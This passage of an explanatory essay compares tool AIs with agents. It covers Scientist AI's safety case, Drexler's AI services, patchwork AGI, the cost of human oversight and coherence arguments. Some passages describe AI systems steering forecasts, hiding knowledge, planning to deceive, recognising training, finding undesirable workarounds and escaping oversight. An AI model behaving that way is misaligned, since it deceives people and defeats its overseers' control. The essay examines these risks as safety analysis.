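Karnofsky had criticised the institute for ignoring tools, which he considered the natural form for AGI because practically all software can run as a tool. Yudkowsky answered that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good had not found the idea obvious either. He added that most software acts without a person's approval. A computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix and a trading program places its orders without displaying a suggestion first. People mostly notice the programs they interact with. Karnofsky could reply that a trading program could display its orders instead of placing them,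 but it would then be too slow to be worth running, which supports Yudkowsky's point about what people build.

Yudkowsky also denied that an oracle would make the institute's work useless, comparing Karnofsky to someone who thinks an expert in selling oranges could not help sell bananas. He argued that the oracle's builders would still need to give it a model of the world and a way to identify the user within that model. Specialists would also have to work out how much safety a person adds by approving the machine's suggestions. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made little progress in stating this problem precisely.

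Karnofsky and Yudkowsky then discussed how the idea would apply to AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Karnofsky proposed keeping AIXI's method of prediction but displaying the results instead of acting on them. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, by combining a huge number of programs that might produce them. He argued that nobody could tell which part of such a program represented a patient or a disease, so there would be nothing intelligible to display. Karnofsky answered that programmers regularly build readable displays for software that does not think as people do.

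### Why no planner can check every plan

The loop in Karnofsky's sketch goes through all possible actions. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps doesn't check all possible routes, and for longer plans checking every possibility is infeasible. With 100 options at each of 10 steps, there are 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ plans. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years. A computer a million times as fast would finish in a little over a day, but adding three more steps to the plan would bring the time back to about 3,200 years.

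A planner therefore has to search selectively. If it keeps only the five most promising options at each step, it has 5¹⁰, or just under 10 million, complete plans to consider. The original computer could get through them in about a quarter of a second, including the time spent on rejected options. But it would consider only one in ten trillion possible plans, so the quality of the plan it finds depends on how it picks the five options.

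To pick them, the program needs a way to judge an unfinished plan. A*, a standard method for finding routes, does this by adding the distance covered so far, *g*, to an estimate of the distance remaining, *h*. It always extends the partial route with the lowest total. If *h* is never too high, A* finds the shortest route, and on a map the straight-line distance is never too high. To save time, a programmer can multiply the estimate by a weight *w* greater than 1:

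*f* = *g* + *w* × *h*

The program then searches more directly toward the destination. It may miss the shortest route, but the one it finds will be at most *w* times as long.

A planner for the real world has no simple measure of progress like straight-line distance, so it has to learn or construct its own estimates. It also has to generate the options, because nobody can list everything a government might do about malaria. It needs a rule for deciding which idea to pursue next and when to stop. Its answer will depend on all of these, as well as on the user's scoring rule, so the user gets a good plan that this particular program could find easily rather than the best possible plan.

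Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how difficult a good search can be. A program can calculate the result of every turn exactly, but it has no quick and perfect measure of how far a position is from the solution. By his account, researchers needed 30 years of mathematics, new programs and a cluster of computers to solve any position in at most 20 moves. He argued that nobody could have done this by running the brain's ordinary planning method on faster hardware, so a planner able to outdo humanity on such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs.

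This makes Karnofsky's planner look less like a formula. Before reporting anything, it would set itself smaller problems, test ideas and write code. Like a chess engine's search, this process does not have to produce an agent that acts in the wider world. But the planner would do much of what coding agents do, and its programmers would have to keep its experiments inside the computer.

### Scientist AI

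The current design closest to Karnofsky's planner is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2025. It combines a world model, which produces theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. The system is meant to have no goals of its own. *AI and World Models* (2026) explains that it would give several possible answers, each with a probability.

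Bengio directs research at LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is developing the design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a formal case for the design's safety. Bengio and his colleagues think much of the danger in current AI comes from training, because language models learn to imitate people, possibly including their drives, and developers then reward the models for answers that people approve of.

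The central part of Scientist AI, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor takes the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05.

Before training, software would sort the data into facts and "communication acts". Measurements, proofs and the results of running a program count as facts. The software would record nearly everything else as something that somebody said. For example, when a company announces that its new drug works, a language model learns to write similar announcements, while the Predictor learns that the company made the claim and treats whether the drug works as unknown.

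It would then weigh the evidence by Bayes' rule. Say that 30% of such drugs work, and that companies announce success for 95% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that don't. The announcement raises the probability that this one works only to about 40%:

0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.40

A trial that succeeds for 80% of working drugs and 10% of useless ones would be much better evidence. On its own, it would raise the probability from 30% to 77%.

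For harder questions, another part, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is, and the system averages over several explanations. The statements are in ordinary language, so a user can read them. This is an answer to the problem Yudkowsky raised about AIXI, at least for reasoning that can be put into words.

Tallinn had worried that an oracle might try to make its answers true. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil, his own team, will lose the World Cup, and then deliberately plays badly. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues use a rule they call consequence-invariance, under which training rewards the Predictor only for how well it explains a fixed set of data, never for anything its answers bring about. Developers may record the later effects of its answers and use them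 to train a new version, but not to choose between versions of the present one.

A forecast can still change the thing it forecasts. If the system reports a 5% chance that a bank will fail, customers may leave their money there, and the forecast may be correct. A forecast of 90% may also be correct, because it may make customers rush to withdraw their money. The Predictor, a neural network, can estimate the effect of publishing either number. A separate program, the scaffold, then chooses which one to publish by explicit rules that people can read, such as preferring the less harmful forecast.

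The scaffold also determines whether the user gets an answer. LawZero describes a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work. Before releasing that number, the scaffold checks how likely serious harm would be if the user saw it and if the user got no answer. In the example, releasing it carries a 30% chance of harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

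The formal rule compares log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which gives more weight to a rise from a very small probability. If the chance of the harm were 1% without the answer and 30% with it, the log-odds would rise from about −4.60 to −0.85, an increase of about 3.75. The scaffold withholds an answer if the increase reaches the designers' limit. Karnofsky's planner had no such check and would have given a malicious user the best plan it found.

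### The safety case and its weak points

Even with harmless training rules, a neural network might turn out to be dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it would raise the risk of a specified harm beyond a chosen limit, even with the guardrail in place. They prove this bound on the chance that training produces one:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of randomly initialised Predictors with about the same error. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

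The proof takes only a few lines, so the conclusion depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together, such as rating every step of an attack as safe. *C* should be small because nothing in training rewards that pattern. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is based on measurements.

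It is harder to be confident about *C*. Random networks that can translate French are also extremely rare, yet training finds them easily because translating French reduces the error. Sorting Predictors by their error accounts for this, but training could still favour some other property that often comes with danger. Bengio and colleagues accept that such accidental links are possible but assume they are limited.

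They also concede that the Predictor could contain information that its answers leave out. AI safety researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer helps only with what the system can put into words. A hidden process in the network could, in principle, produce sensible explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

One of their own examples shows a gap in consequence-invariance. In it, a quantity moves up or down at random, and the published forecasts influence which way it goes. A stricter form of the rule, based on symmetry, stops the Predictor from steering the quantity towards a particular value above zero, because it would have to pull equally towards the matching value below. But the Predictor could still always pull the quantity back to zero.

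Yudkowsky's complaint about parts that nobody knows how to build also applies here. Bengio and colleagues state what sorting facts from claims must achieve, but they give no finished method. The designers must also define which outcomes count as harmful. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition able to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human values, though they think their system can manage with an imperfect one. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which would not hold if a doctor needed the answer to treat a patient.

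Even a good predictor needs a search. It can score any proposed plan, but something has to find the few worth scoring among the 10²⁰ plans. LawZero's *Research* describes a generator that proposes ideas and a separate, neutral estimator that judges them. The proof covers only the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and larger agents built on the Predictor among the proof's exclusions. Tallinn's outer loop would be one of these larger agents.

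### What LawZero has built

LawZero has published papers but not a finished Scientist AI. One of its experiments tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, not Scientist AI. Researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it processed a particular sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could often answer perfectly. Developers use one of the tested kinds of disturbance when training models, so a model might learn to recognise when it is being trained. This matters for any safety test that assumes a model behaves the same in training and in use.

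Weights & Biases' *Yoshua Bengio launches a non-profit 'LawZero'* puts LawZero's initial funding at around $30 million and lists Tallinn as a backer. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components of Scientist AI at scale. LawZero has also proposed experiments to check the assumptions behind its safety case.

Its first product may be a guardrail rather than an adviser that people consult. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models. An AI agent would propose an action, the Predictor would estimate the chance of harm, and software would block the action if the chance was too high. The Predictor would still only report, but to another program rather than a person, and the agent would carry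 out whatever that program allowed.

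## Many specialised services in place of one general mind

Karnofsky's planner and Bengio's Scientist AI would each be a single system that knows about nearly everything. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubted that anyone needs to build such a system. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that many AI systems with limited jobs could together do everything people expect from an AGI, which he called "comprehensive AI services". He wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, next door to Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* is the best-known account of the danger from a single, very powerful agent.

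A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a person or another program. Translation and web search are services, and so is recognising pedestrians for the steering system of a self-driving car.

### A service that makes other services

Drexler starts from how people develop AI. Some researchers invent training methods, while others write benchmarks, search for better network designs or work on chips. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none requires someone who can do everything. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate these too, one at a time. By 2017, programs were already finding better network designs and training rules by trial and error, although people still had to define the range of options to search.

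Automating this work would produce the feedback loop that Good described without any program having to rewrite itself. One set of tools would build a better set, and people could test each new program before releasing it. Yudkowsky's Elisson, by contrast, had to rewrite itself. Drexler thought that making a system do this complicated the engineering and brought no benefit. A maker of self-driving cars, for instance, does better to collect data from its whole fleet and send every car the same improved software than to let each car modify itself.

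Drexler argues that a collection of specialised services can be as general as an AGI, even though no single service in it has to be. Developing a new service is itself a task, so other services can do it, building whatever is missing when a client asks for something new.

He discusses biomedical research as an example, and doubts that any developer would treat it as one job for one machine to learn. Suppose a health ministry wants a vaccine against a new respiratory virus. Under his scheme, the request might pass through these services:

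1. A consulting service asks the ministry who needs the vaccine, how cold clinics can keep it and what it may cost, then writes a specification.
2. A search service collects published research on the virus and on vaccines against its relatives.
3. A prediction service estimates the shapes of the virus's proteins, and several competing design services propose vaccines.
4. A critic service looks for reasons why each design might fail.
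5. A laboratory service plans experiments, technicians or robots carry them out, and the results go back to the design services.
6. A service that predicts human approval points out parts of the trial plan that patients or doctors would probably object to. Officials then decide whether the trial goes ahead.
7. A monitoring service looks for side effects once people start receiving the vaccine.

If no service in the collection could predict how long the vaccine will last in a hot warehouse, a coordinating service would pass the problem to the development services. They would gather data on how similar vaccines decay, train a model on it, test the model and add it to the collection, where later clients with the same problem could use it.

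Every program in this chain does its job and stops. The goal of ending the epidemic belongs to the ministry. Some of the programs may be agents, such as one that runs a laboratory robot for an afternoon. Drexler did not object to agents with limited tasks, which he regarded as one of many products the development services could supply. He saw no practical need for a general agent with open-ended goals, but so many people had dreamed of one that he expected them to build it anyway unless somebody prevented it.

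### Learning without acting, and ability without ambition

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by what it can do, and Bostrom defined superintelligence similarly. Drexler objected that people also call a child intelligent for learning quickly, even if the child can't do much yet. An expert can be brilliant without learning anything new. Drexler imagined a scientist who still solves hard problems after taking a drug that blocks new long-term memories. Learning and competence normally go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them.

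| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Performance and learning | Go together | Can be separate |
| Experience | One person's, in sequence | Pooled from many copies, in parallel |
| Learning from experience | Automatic | Optional |
| Passing on knowledge | Teaching and study | Download |

A developer can therefore train a system, test it and release it as a fixed product. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the report, thought this missed part of the danger. A program with a fixed network can still read a textbook, keep notes and use them later in the same job. Coding agents already do something like this when they run a program, read the error message and correct the code.

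Drexler separates ability from goals in a similar way. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but using it for anything other than translation would waste computing power. Bostrom had argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, which is usually taken as a warning that a brilliant machine might pursue something terrible. Drexler points out that "any goal" includes small goals with a deadline. Safety researchers expect an agent with open-ended goals to protect itself and gather resources because both help with almost any long-term aim, but neither helps a program that has two seconds to translate a paragraph.

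Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, questioned this in a discussion with Shah. Shah had suggested splitting a long task between a plan maker, which thinks for an hour and returns a plan, and a plan executor, which carries out the next step. Dai asked what would stop the plan maker from returning a plan to cure cancer that involved deceiving anyone who might interfere. The time limit restricts how long the plan maker works, but its plan can still extend over decades and affect everyone. Shah accepted the point, though he thought the danger would be easier to handle in a plan that somebody can read and reject than inside a single agent. As with Tallinn's loop, that protection disappears if the owner connects the plan maker directly to the executor.

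### The case for one integrated system

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the model with Drexler over several months before publishing his objections in *Comments on CAIS* in January 2019. He agrees that services could replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone builds a superhuman AGI. A program trained on court documents, for example, might imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding the law as they do. But he doubts that a collection of services could stay ahead of a unified agent. He argues that powerful services would each be hard to make safe, while weak ones would be hard to combine into something competitive.

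One reason is that some tasks are hard to split between services. Ngo's example is the essay he was writing, which required him to keep a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind throughout. That impression drew on much of his background knowledge and kept changing as he wrote, and he couldn't see how one service would form it and pass it to another that wrote essays. The parts of a brain developed their roles without anyone assigning them. If training can produce useful parts in the same way, Ngo expects the result to outperform a system whose parts have to make sense to people.

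He adds that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If a thousand services all need memory, language and common sense, building these separately for each one is wasteful, and a single system that had them could learn new tasks quickly. A collection of services also needs a coordinator. In the vaccine example, the coordinating service would have to understand the whole project and follow it for years, so it would look much like the general agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

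Shah made a related prediction about "end-to-end" training, in which developers train a whole system on the final result instead of designing its parts separately. He expected this approach to perform best at any given task once there was enough data, computing power and model capacity. Until then, a structured system often does better. He therefore expected that people would use combinations of services for the hardest tasks of the time, and that single systems would later take over those tasks. This happened with OpenAI's entries in programming contests, where o3 outperformed the specially engineered o1-ioi.

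Drexler replied to Shah that a single agent seems simpler only because nobody has described what is inside it, and that whatever would let an agent combine its skills should also let separate services work together. He also argued that most skills are largely unrelated, so a system that plans chemical syntheses would gain little from a direct link to one that reads ancient Greek. Findings by Hamidieh and colleagues partly support each side, since mathematical text seemed to help models with programming while books did not.

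### What foundation models changed

A month after Drexler's report came out, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early language model. In 2023, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett argued that the report had missed how much the services would share. He took it to mean that developers would train a separate model from scratch for every task, though he acknowledged that Drexler may not have meant this. Training separately is practical when models are small, but extremely wasteful when a good model takes a huge amount of computing power.

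Barnett illustrates this with invented prices. Suppose automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, but developers could instead build a general model for $999 billion and adapt it to each task for $1 billion. The first task costs the same either way. For 100 tasks, separate models would cost $100 trillion, while the shared model and its adaptations would cost about $1.1 trillion.

The shared model also changes when companies automate tasks. With separate models, they would automate the most profitable tasks first and reach the others gradually. In Barnett's example, they can automate almost nothing until the general model exists, and almost everything soon afterwards. He accepts that the real change would be less abrupt, because generality comes by degrees and each GPT model was more general than the last. He also expects the industry to be highly concentrated, since few companies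 can pay for a leading model. He warns that a flaw in one may carry over to every service built on it. Specialised versions would still exist because they are cheaper to run, since a translation program, for example, doesn't need all the abilities of a chief executive.

Drexler published his own reassessment the same year. He thought his general model fitted the facts quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems behind specialised services, and now a single technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. But developers still adapted it to particular jobs through further training and instructions, and he concluded from this that general ability makes specialisation easier. Language models had also learned a great deal about the world from text, without having to act in it, which fitted his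 separation of learning from acting.

He had argued that combining so many abilities in one agent would make it more complicated than a set of services, but he now wrote that language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)". He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them even though services made them less valuable. He thought that language models have no goals of their own but can play a character who does, including a dangerous one.

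The broadest version of Drexler's model is hard to disprove, because he defines comprehensive services to include everything an AGI could do, so even a general assistant counts as a service. Ngo had already complained that a vague idea of AGI was being replaced by an equally vague idea of a service. Drexler's more specific expectation, that broad ability would come from combining narrow systems, has done badly. Developers built general models first and then made many of the narrow products from them. His claim that ability does not require open-ended goals has held up better, since a general model can translate a text without pursuing any further goal, although companies have had commercial reasons to build agents too.

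### What specialised systems have done for science

Some of the best examples of Drexler's services come from scientific research, where narrow systems were useful long before foundation models. In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, connected two groups of medical papers whose authors seemed unaware of each other. One group reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, often have unusually thick blood and platelets that clump easily. The other reported that fish oil makes blood less thick and platelets less likely to clump. Swanson suggested that fish oil might therefore help Raynaud's patients. A small controlled trial in 1989 found that it helped those whose symptoms were not caused by an underlying disease.

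He reasoned that if A affects B, and B affects C, then A may affect C. The computers of 1986 only retrieved papers, and Swanson did the rest of the work himself, though he later helped write software to automate part of the search. But such chains are extremely common. If a substance affects 100 things in the body, and each of those affects 100 diseases, there are up to 10,000 possible treatments, most of them useless. Like Karnofsky's planner, a literature search needs a way to pick out the few worth testing.

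AlphaFold automated a much harder step, finding a protein's structure, which can take months or years in a laboratory. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on structures that experimenters had already worked out, and by 2022 a public database held its predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold 2's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024.

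AlphaFold's effect on research is harder to measure than the number of its predictions. In 2025 the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, found that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted more new experimental structures than structural biologists who did not. This suggests that the predictions help with experiments and have not simply replaced them. It is weaker evidence that AlphaFold caused the whole difference, because more productive laboratories may have adopted it sooner.

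Neither system has been transformative by the definition used here. AlphaFold has changed one stage of biological research, whereas the industrial revolution changed how most people in the affected countries lived and worked. In the vaccine example, AlphaFold would supply the protein shapes in the third step, and other services or people would do nearly everything else. Karnofsky's examples include major contributions to science, and AlphaFold is one, but it has not caused a change as large as the industrial revolution. It also does far too little of scientists' work to meet the longer version of his definition.

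This is consistent with Drexler's view, because he expected the transformation to come from the whole collection of services. Speeding up one step saves little time while the others stay slow, but the collection could have a much larger effect once it covered most of the steps.

### General ability spread over many systems

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind update Drexler's idea in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do, and suggest that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself.

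In one example, somebody asks agent A for a financial report on a company. A gets agent B to find market news and company filings, and agent C to extract figures such as revenue from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to look for trends, and A combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

They expect such groups mainly for economic reasons. The best model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best model became cheap, a specialised one might be slightly cheaper. Progress would depend partly on software that sends each task to the right agent, and on common standards that let agents find and use each other's skills. Two such standards, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, already exist.

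The financial report is weak evidence that AGI would need many agents. A single coding agent can search for documents, read them and run programs, and agents B, C and D could be the same language model with different instructions. Tomašev and colleagues also point to the limits of individual agents, including that most models could not yet handle software tasks that take people three hours. METR has since estimated that the leading models can handle much longer tasks. As single models improve, fewer tasks need a group of agents, much as Shah predicted. The argument from cost does not depend on these limits, so it is likely to remain valid for longer.

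Tomašev and colleagues also differ from Drexler over whether a collection of AI systems could itself be an agent. Drexler held that a system of competing services is not a single agent, even if each service is one, though he wanted more research on whether services could start to behave like an agent together. Tomašev and colleagues compare a group of AI agents to a corporation, which can have aims that differ from those of its employees. They think a patchwork could be an agent in its own right, even if no one designed it.

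A patchwork AGI might also be hard to notice. A better program for distributing tasks could suddenly turn existing agents into one, or the change could be too gradual to date. People might be part of it, doing laboratory work or other narrow jobs while the agents set the objectives. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups that regularly solve problems, across many subjects, that no member could solve alone. They would also confine agents to controlled markets and have people check any action that affects the outside world. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls these markets "sandbox economies" and notes that an unplanned one with fully open borders would amount to AI agents taking part in the ordinary economy.

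Whether a group does better than its members depends partly on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents each answer 80% of questions correctly and the group goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the group is right in 89.6% of cases:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If all three fail on the same questions, the group is right only 80% of the time, and two of the agents add nothing. Agents that share a foundation model are likely to fall in between. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) therefore argues for groups of deliberately different agents. It also warns against putting them all in one hierarchy, where a cautious manager agent might reject an unusual idea before another agent could develop it. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in copies of one model, because copies are less likely to have conflicting aims.

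Researchers have begun to study these questions by experiment. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) compares seven ways of organising agents on 8,000 simulated office tasks and varies how often the agents' errors coincide. It also tests real models on work such as software repair and legal review. It presents the results as evidence about how groups of agents work, not as estimates of how well AI agents perform in general.

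Testing whether general ability would emerge without a designer requires a group that nobody has organised. *Superminds Test* (2026) studies such a group on MoltBook, a social platform for AI agents. The researchers add their own agents, which post questions with known answers, and observe how the others respond. They test whether a discussion finds solutions that individual agents can't, whether agents combine facts from several contributors, and whether they pay attention to each other's posts at all. By this standard, even a large population of capable agents is collectively intelligent only if the agents use what the others write.

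The same reasoning could apply beyond AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that many AGIs working together could exceed the abilities of any one of them, as a research institute can solve problems no single scientist could. How much a larger group helps depends on the work. Ten agents can read 1,000 papers in about a tenth of the time one would take, if each reads a different 100. They save much less time on a proof where each step depends on the last, and they may use far more computing power in total than one agent would.

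## Why tools get turned into agents

Drexler expected most AI services to do a job and stop, and he considered agents optional. Six years later, Tomašev and colleagues assumed that the members of a patchwork AGI would be agents. In between, developers had connected language models, which only produce text, to software that acts on the text. This took little engineering and saved people a great deal of time. Some writers also see a deeper reason to build agents, that a system able to act will learn more and think better.

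### From answers to actions

A few lines of code around a language model are enough to make an agent:

```
history = [goal]
while True:
    reply = model(history)
    history.append(reply)
    if is_final(reply):
        break
    result = run(reply)
    history.append(result)
```

Suppose the goal is to free up space on a full laptop. `model` returns a command that lists the largest files, `run` executes it, and the loop adds the list to the history. The list includes a 40-gigabyte folder of old videos, so on the next pass the model writes a command to check when anyone last opened them. It then writes a command to delete them. Finally, it replies that it has freed 40 gigabytes, and the loop ends.

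A chatbot can use the same `model` function. If someone asks a chatbot for help with a full laptop disk, copies the command it suggests, runs it and pastes the output back, they are doing the job of `run` by hand. Replacing the person takes one line of code, as it did in the loop that Tallinn put around Karnofsky's planner. A tool and an agent differ only in the last step. Karnofsky saw this as a reason why nobody has to build an agent, but it also makes a tool very easy to turn into one.

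The loop alone does not make a good agent, because errors accumulate. If a model gets 98% of its steps right and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 50-step job only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). At 99.9% per step, it would succeed 95% of the time. Real agents can do better by noticing a mistake and trying something else, so developers now train models inside the loop and reward them for finishing the whole job.

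That training changes the model as well as its surroundings. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University, said in an interview for WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that companies deliberately make their models very persistent, and that a model that runs into trouble may then find "creative and undesirable workarounds". A model trained this way has learned to keep pursuing a result, unlike Karnofsky's planner.

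### What it costs to wait for a person

Imagine that an agent needs 60 steps to check a company's invoices and pay them. Each step takes ten seconds, and the computing costs $2 in total. An accountant who earns $60 an hour needs 50 seconds to read and approve a step. The company can choose how much the accountant approves:

| What the accountant approves | Time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 60 minutes | $52 |
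| Only the three steps that move money | 12.5 minutes | $4.50 |
| Nothing | 10 minutes | $2 |

Full supervision becomes a greater disadvantage as models improve. A model ten times as fast would finish the job alone in one minute, but the company would still wait 51 minutes if the accountant approved every step. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes a trading program in which a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. Speeding up the program can never more than double the firm's trading speed, and the firm will lose to rivals who have removed the overseer.

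Supervision can still be worth paying for. Approving every step adds $50 to the cost of the invoice job. If this prevents a disaster in one job out of 100, it saves money when the average disaster costs more than $5,000. A company might therefore supervise an agent that can empty its bank account but not one that tidies its files. Removing people can be expensive too. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Gwern finds this unsurprising in an industry that can't keep many people in the loop.

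Approving only the three payments keeps nearly all the saving. OpenAI took a similar approach with ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, which can browse websites and fill in forms but asks before doing something consequential, such as buying a product. This approach depends on recognising the dangerous steps in advance and on having a person who can still judge them.

Chess shows how that ability can disappear. Gwern recounts that in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let the program suggest moves and picked among them. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings. A human check can start out useful and end up making the system worse. Chess games have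 a clear winner, so players could find out when their interventions had stopped helping, but a hospital or a government department may not find out for years.

### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern also argues that agents will beat tools even at the tools' own job of working out answers. Learning involves many choices, he says, and a system does better if it makes them itself.

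Say a program has to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,024 degrees at which a new alloy fails. If it can only study measurements collected beforehand, it may need about a thousand of them, one for each degree. If it can choose its own tests, it starts at 512 degrees. If the alloy survives, the answer is higher, so the program tries 768. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests are enough (2¹⁰ = 1,024). In general, locating the answer within a fraction *ε* of the range takes about log(1/*ε*) chosen tests, compared with about 1/*ε* measurements collected beforehand.

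He finds similar choices at every level of machine learning. While computing an answer, a neural network can concentrate on the relevant parts of its input or spend longer on a hard question. During training, a system can pick the examples it will learn most from. For example, a program that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat needs more photographs of cats. Systems can also search for better designs for neural networks, including their own.

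The most powerful choices a system can make involve trying things out. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, began by learning to predict the moves in records of human games. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that had never appeared in human games. The benefit is even clearer for a robot arm learning to grip an object. A large collection of random movements would probably include no successful grips, so a system that studied only those movements would have nothing to learn from. A robot that can test its best attempt and adjust it will eventually pick the object up.

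Gwern adds a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose only to answer, as a tool does, so it should match any tool and sometimes beat it. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and enough time to make up for what it loses by exploring. Gwern also concedes that agents are harder to build and can take much more computing power to train.

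The argument uses the word "action" broadly enough to include a network's choice of which words in a sentence to weight most heavily. A network can make that choice without being able to delete files, and Karnofsky's planner could make similar choices and still be a tool. AlphaGo played its practice games inside a computer, and AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from a fixed dataset, without running any experiments. These examples show that a capable system needs to search and choose, as Yudkowsky had argued about planners, but not that it needs access to the outside world.

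Access matters most where nobody has good data or an accurate simulation, as with the alloy. Even there, the program could print the next temperature to test and wait for a technician. It would learn just as much from ten tests as a program that controlled the furnace, only more slowly. The delay hardly matters for a problem that needs ten tests, but it would make the tool useless for one that needs a million. Much of the technical advantage of controlling the furnace is therefore the same as the economic advantage.

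### Whether competence implies goals

If skill at hard tasks always brought goals with it, nobody could build a very capable tool, even if buyers wanted one. A well-known argument that skill does bring goals starts from the idea that inconsistent preferences waste resources. For example, a purchasing program might prefer supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A, and pay $10 each time it switches to a supplier it prefers. Starting with C, it pays to switch to B, then to A, then back to C. It has spent $30 to return to its original supplier, and a salesman could repeat the cycle until the program ran out of money.

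An agent can avoid such losses by having preferences that fit together. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved what follows if preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
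- Independence: adding the same third possibility to two gambles, with the same probability, doesn't change which one it prefers.

The agent's choices then look as if it assigns a number, or utility, to each outcome and always picks the option with the highest average utility. If A is worth 10, B 4 and C 0, it will prefer B to a gamble with a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C, which is worth 3 on average. It will prefer the gamble once the chance of A passes 40%. Yudkowsky and others concluded that a highly capable AI, which would rarely waste resources, would probably look as if it maximises some utility function. Many of them add that more resources would help it maximise almost any such function.

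Rohin Shah objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that this conclusion is empty unless someone specifies what the utility function is about. The function could assign 1 to every history of the world in which a robot twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. The twitching robot then maximises utility perfectly, although it isn't trying to achieve anything. Even the purchasing program can count as a maximiser, if its utility function values going round in circles at more than $10 a switch. Karnofsky had made the same point about Google Maps in 2012.

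In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked a different step, arguing that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid being exploited. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that an agent's preferences are complete, but they don't have to be. Suppose the program's preferences are incomplete, so that it has no preference between suppliers A and B, even if A adds a $10 fee, though it prefers A without the fee to A with it. A salesman might get it to swap A for B, and then B for A with the fee, leaving it $10 worse off. The program can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up A, it will refuse A with the fee.

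John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent like this resembles a committee in which every member has a veto, and that the members would gain by making a deal. For example, one member might care about price and another about quality. Half of the offers they receive improve price by 10 points and reduce quality by 1, and the other half do the opposite. Each offer makes one member worse off, and that member vetoes it. If the members agree in advance to accept every offer, each gains 4.5 points per offer on average. The committee would then trade price against quality at a fixed rate, as an agent with complete preferences does.

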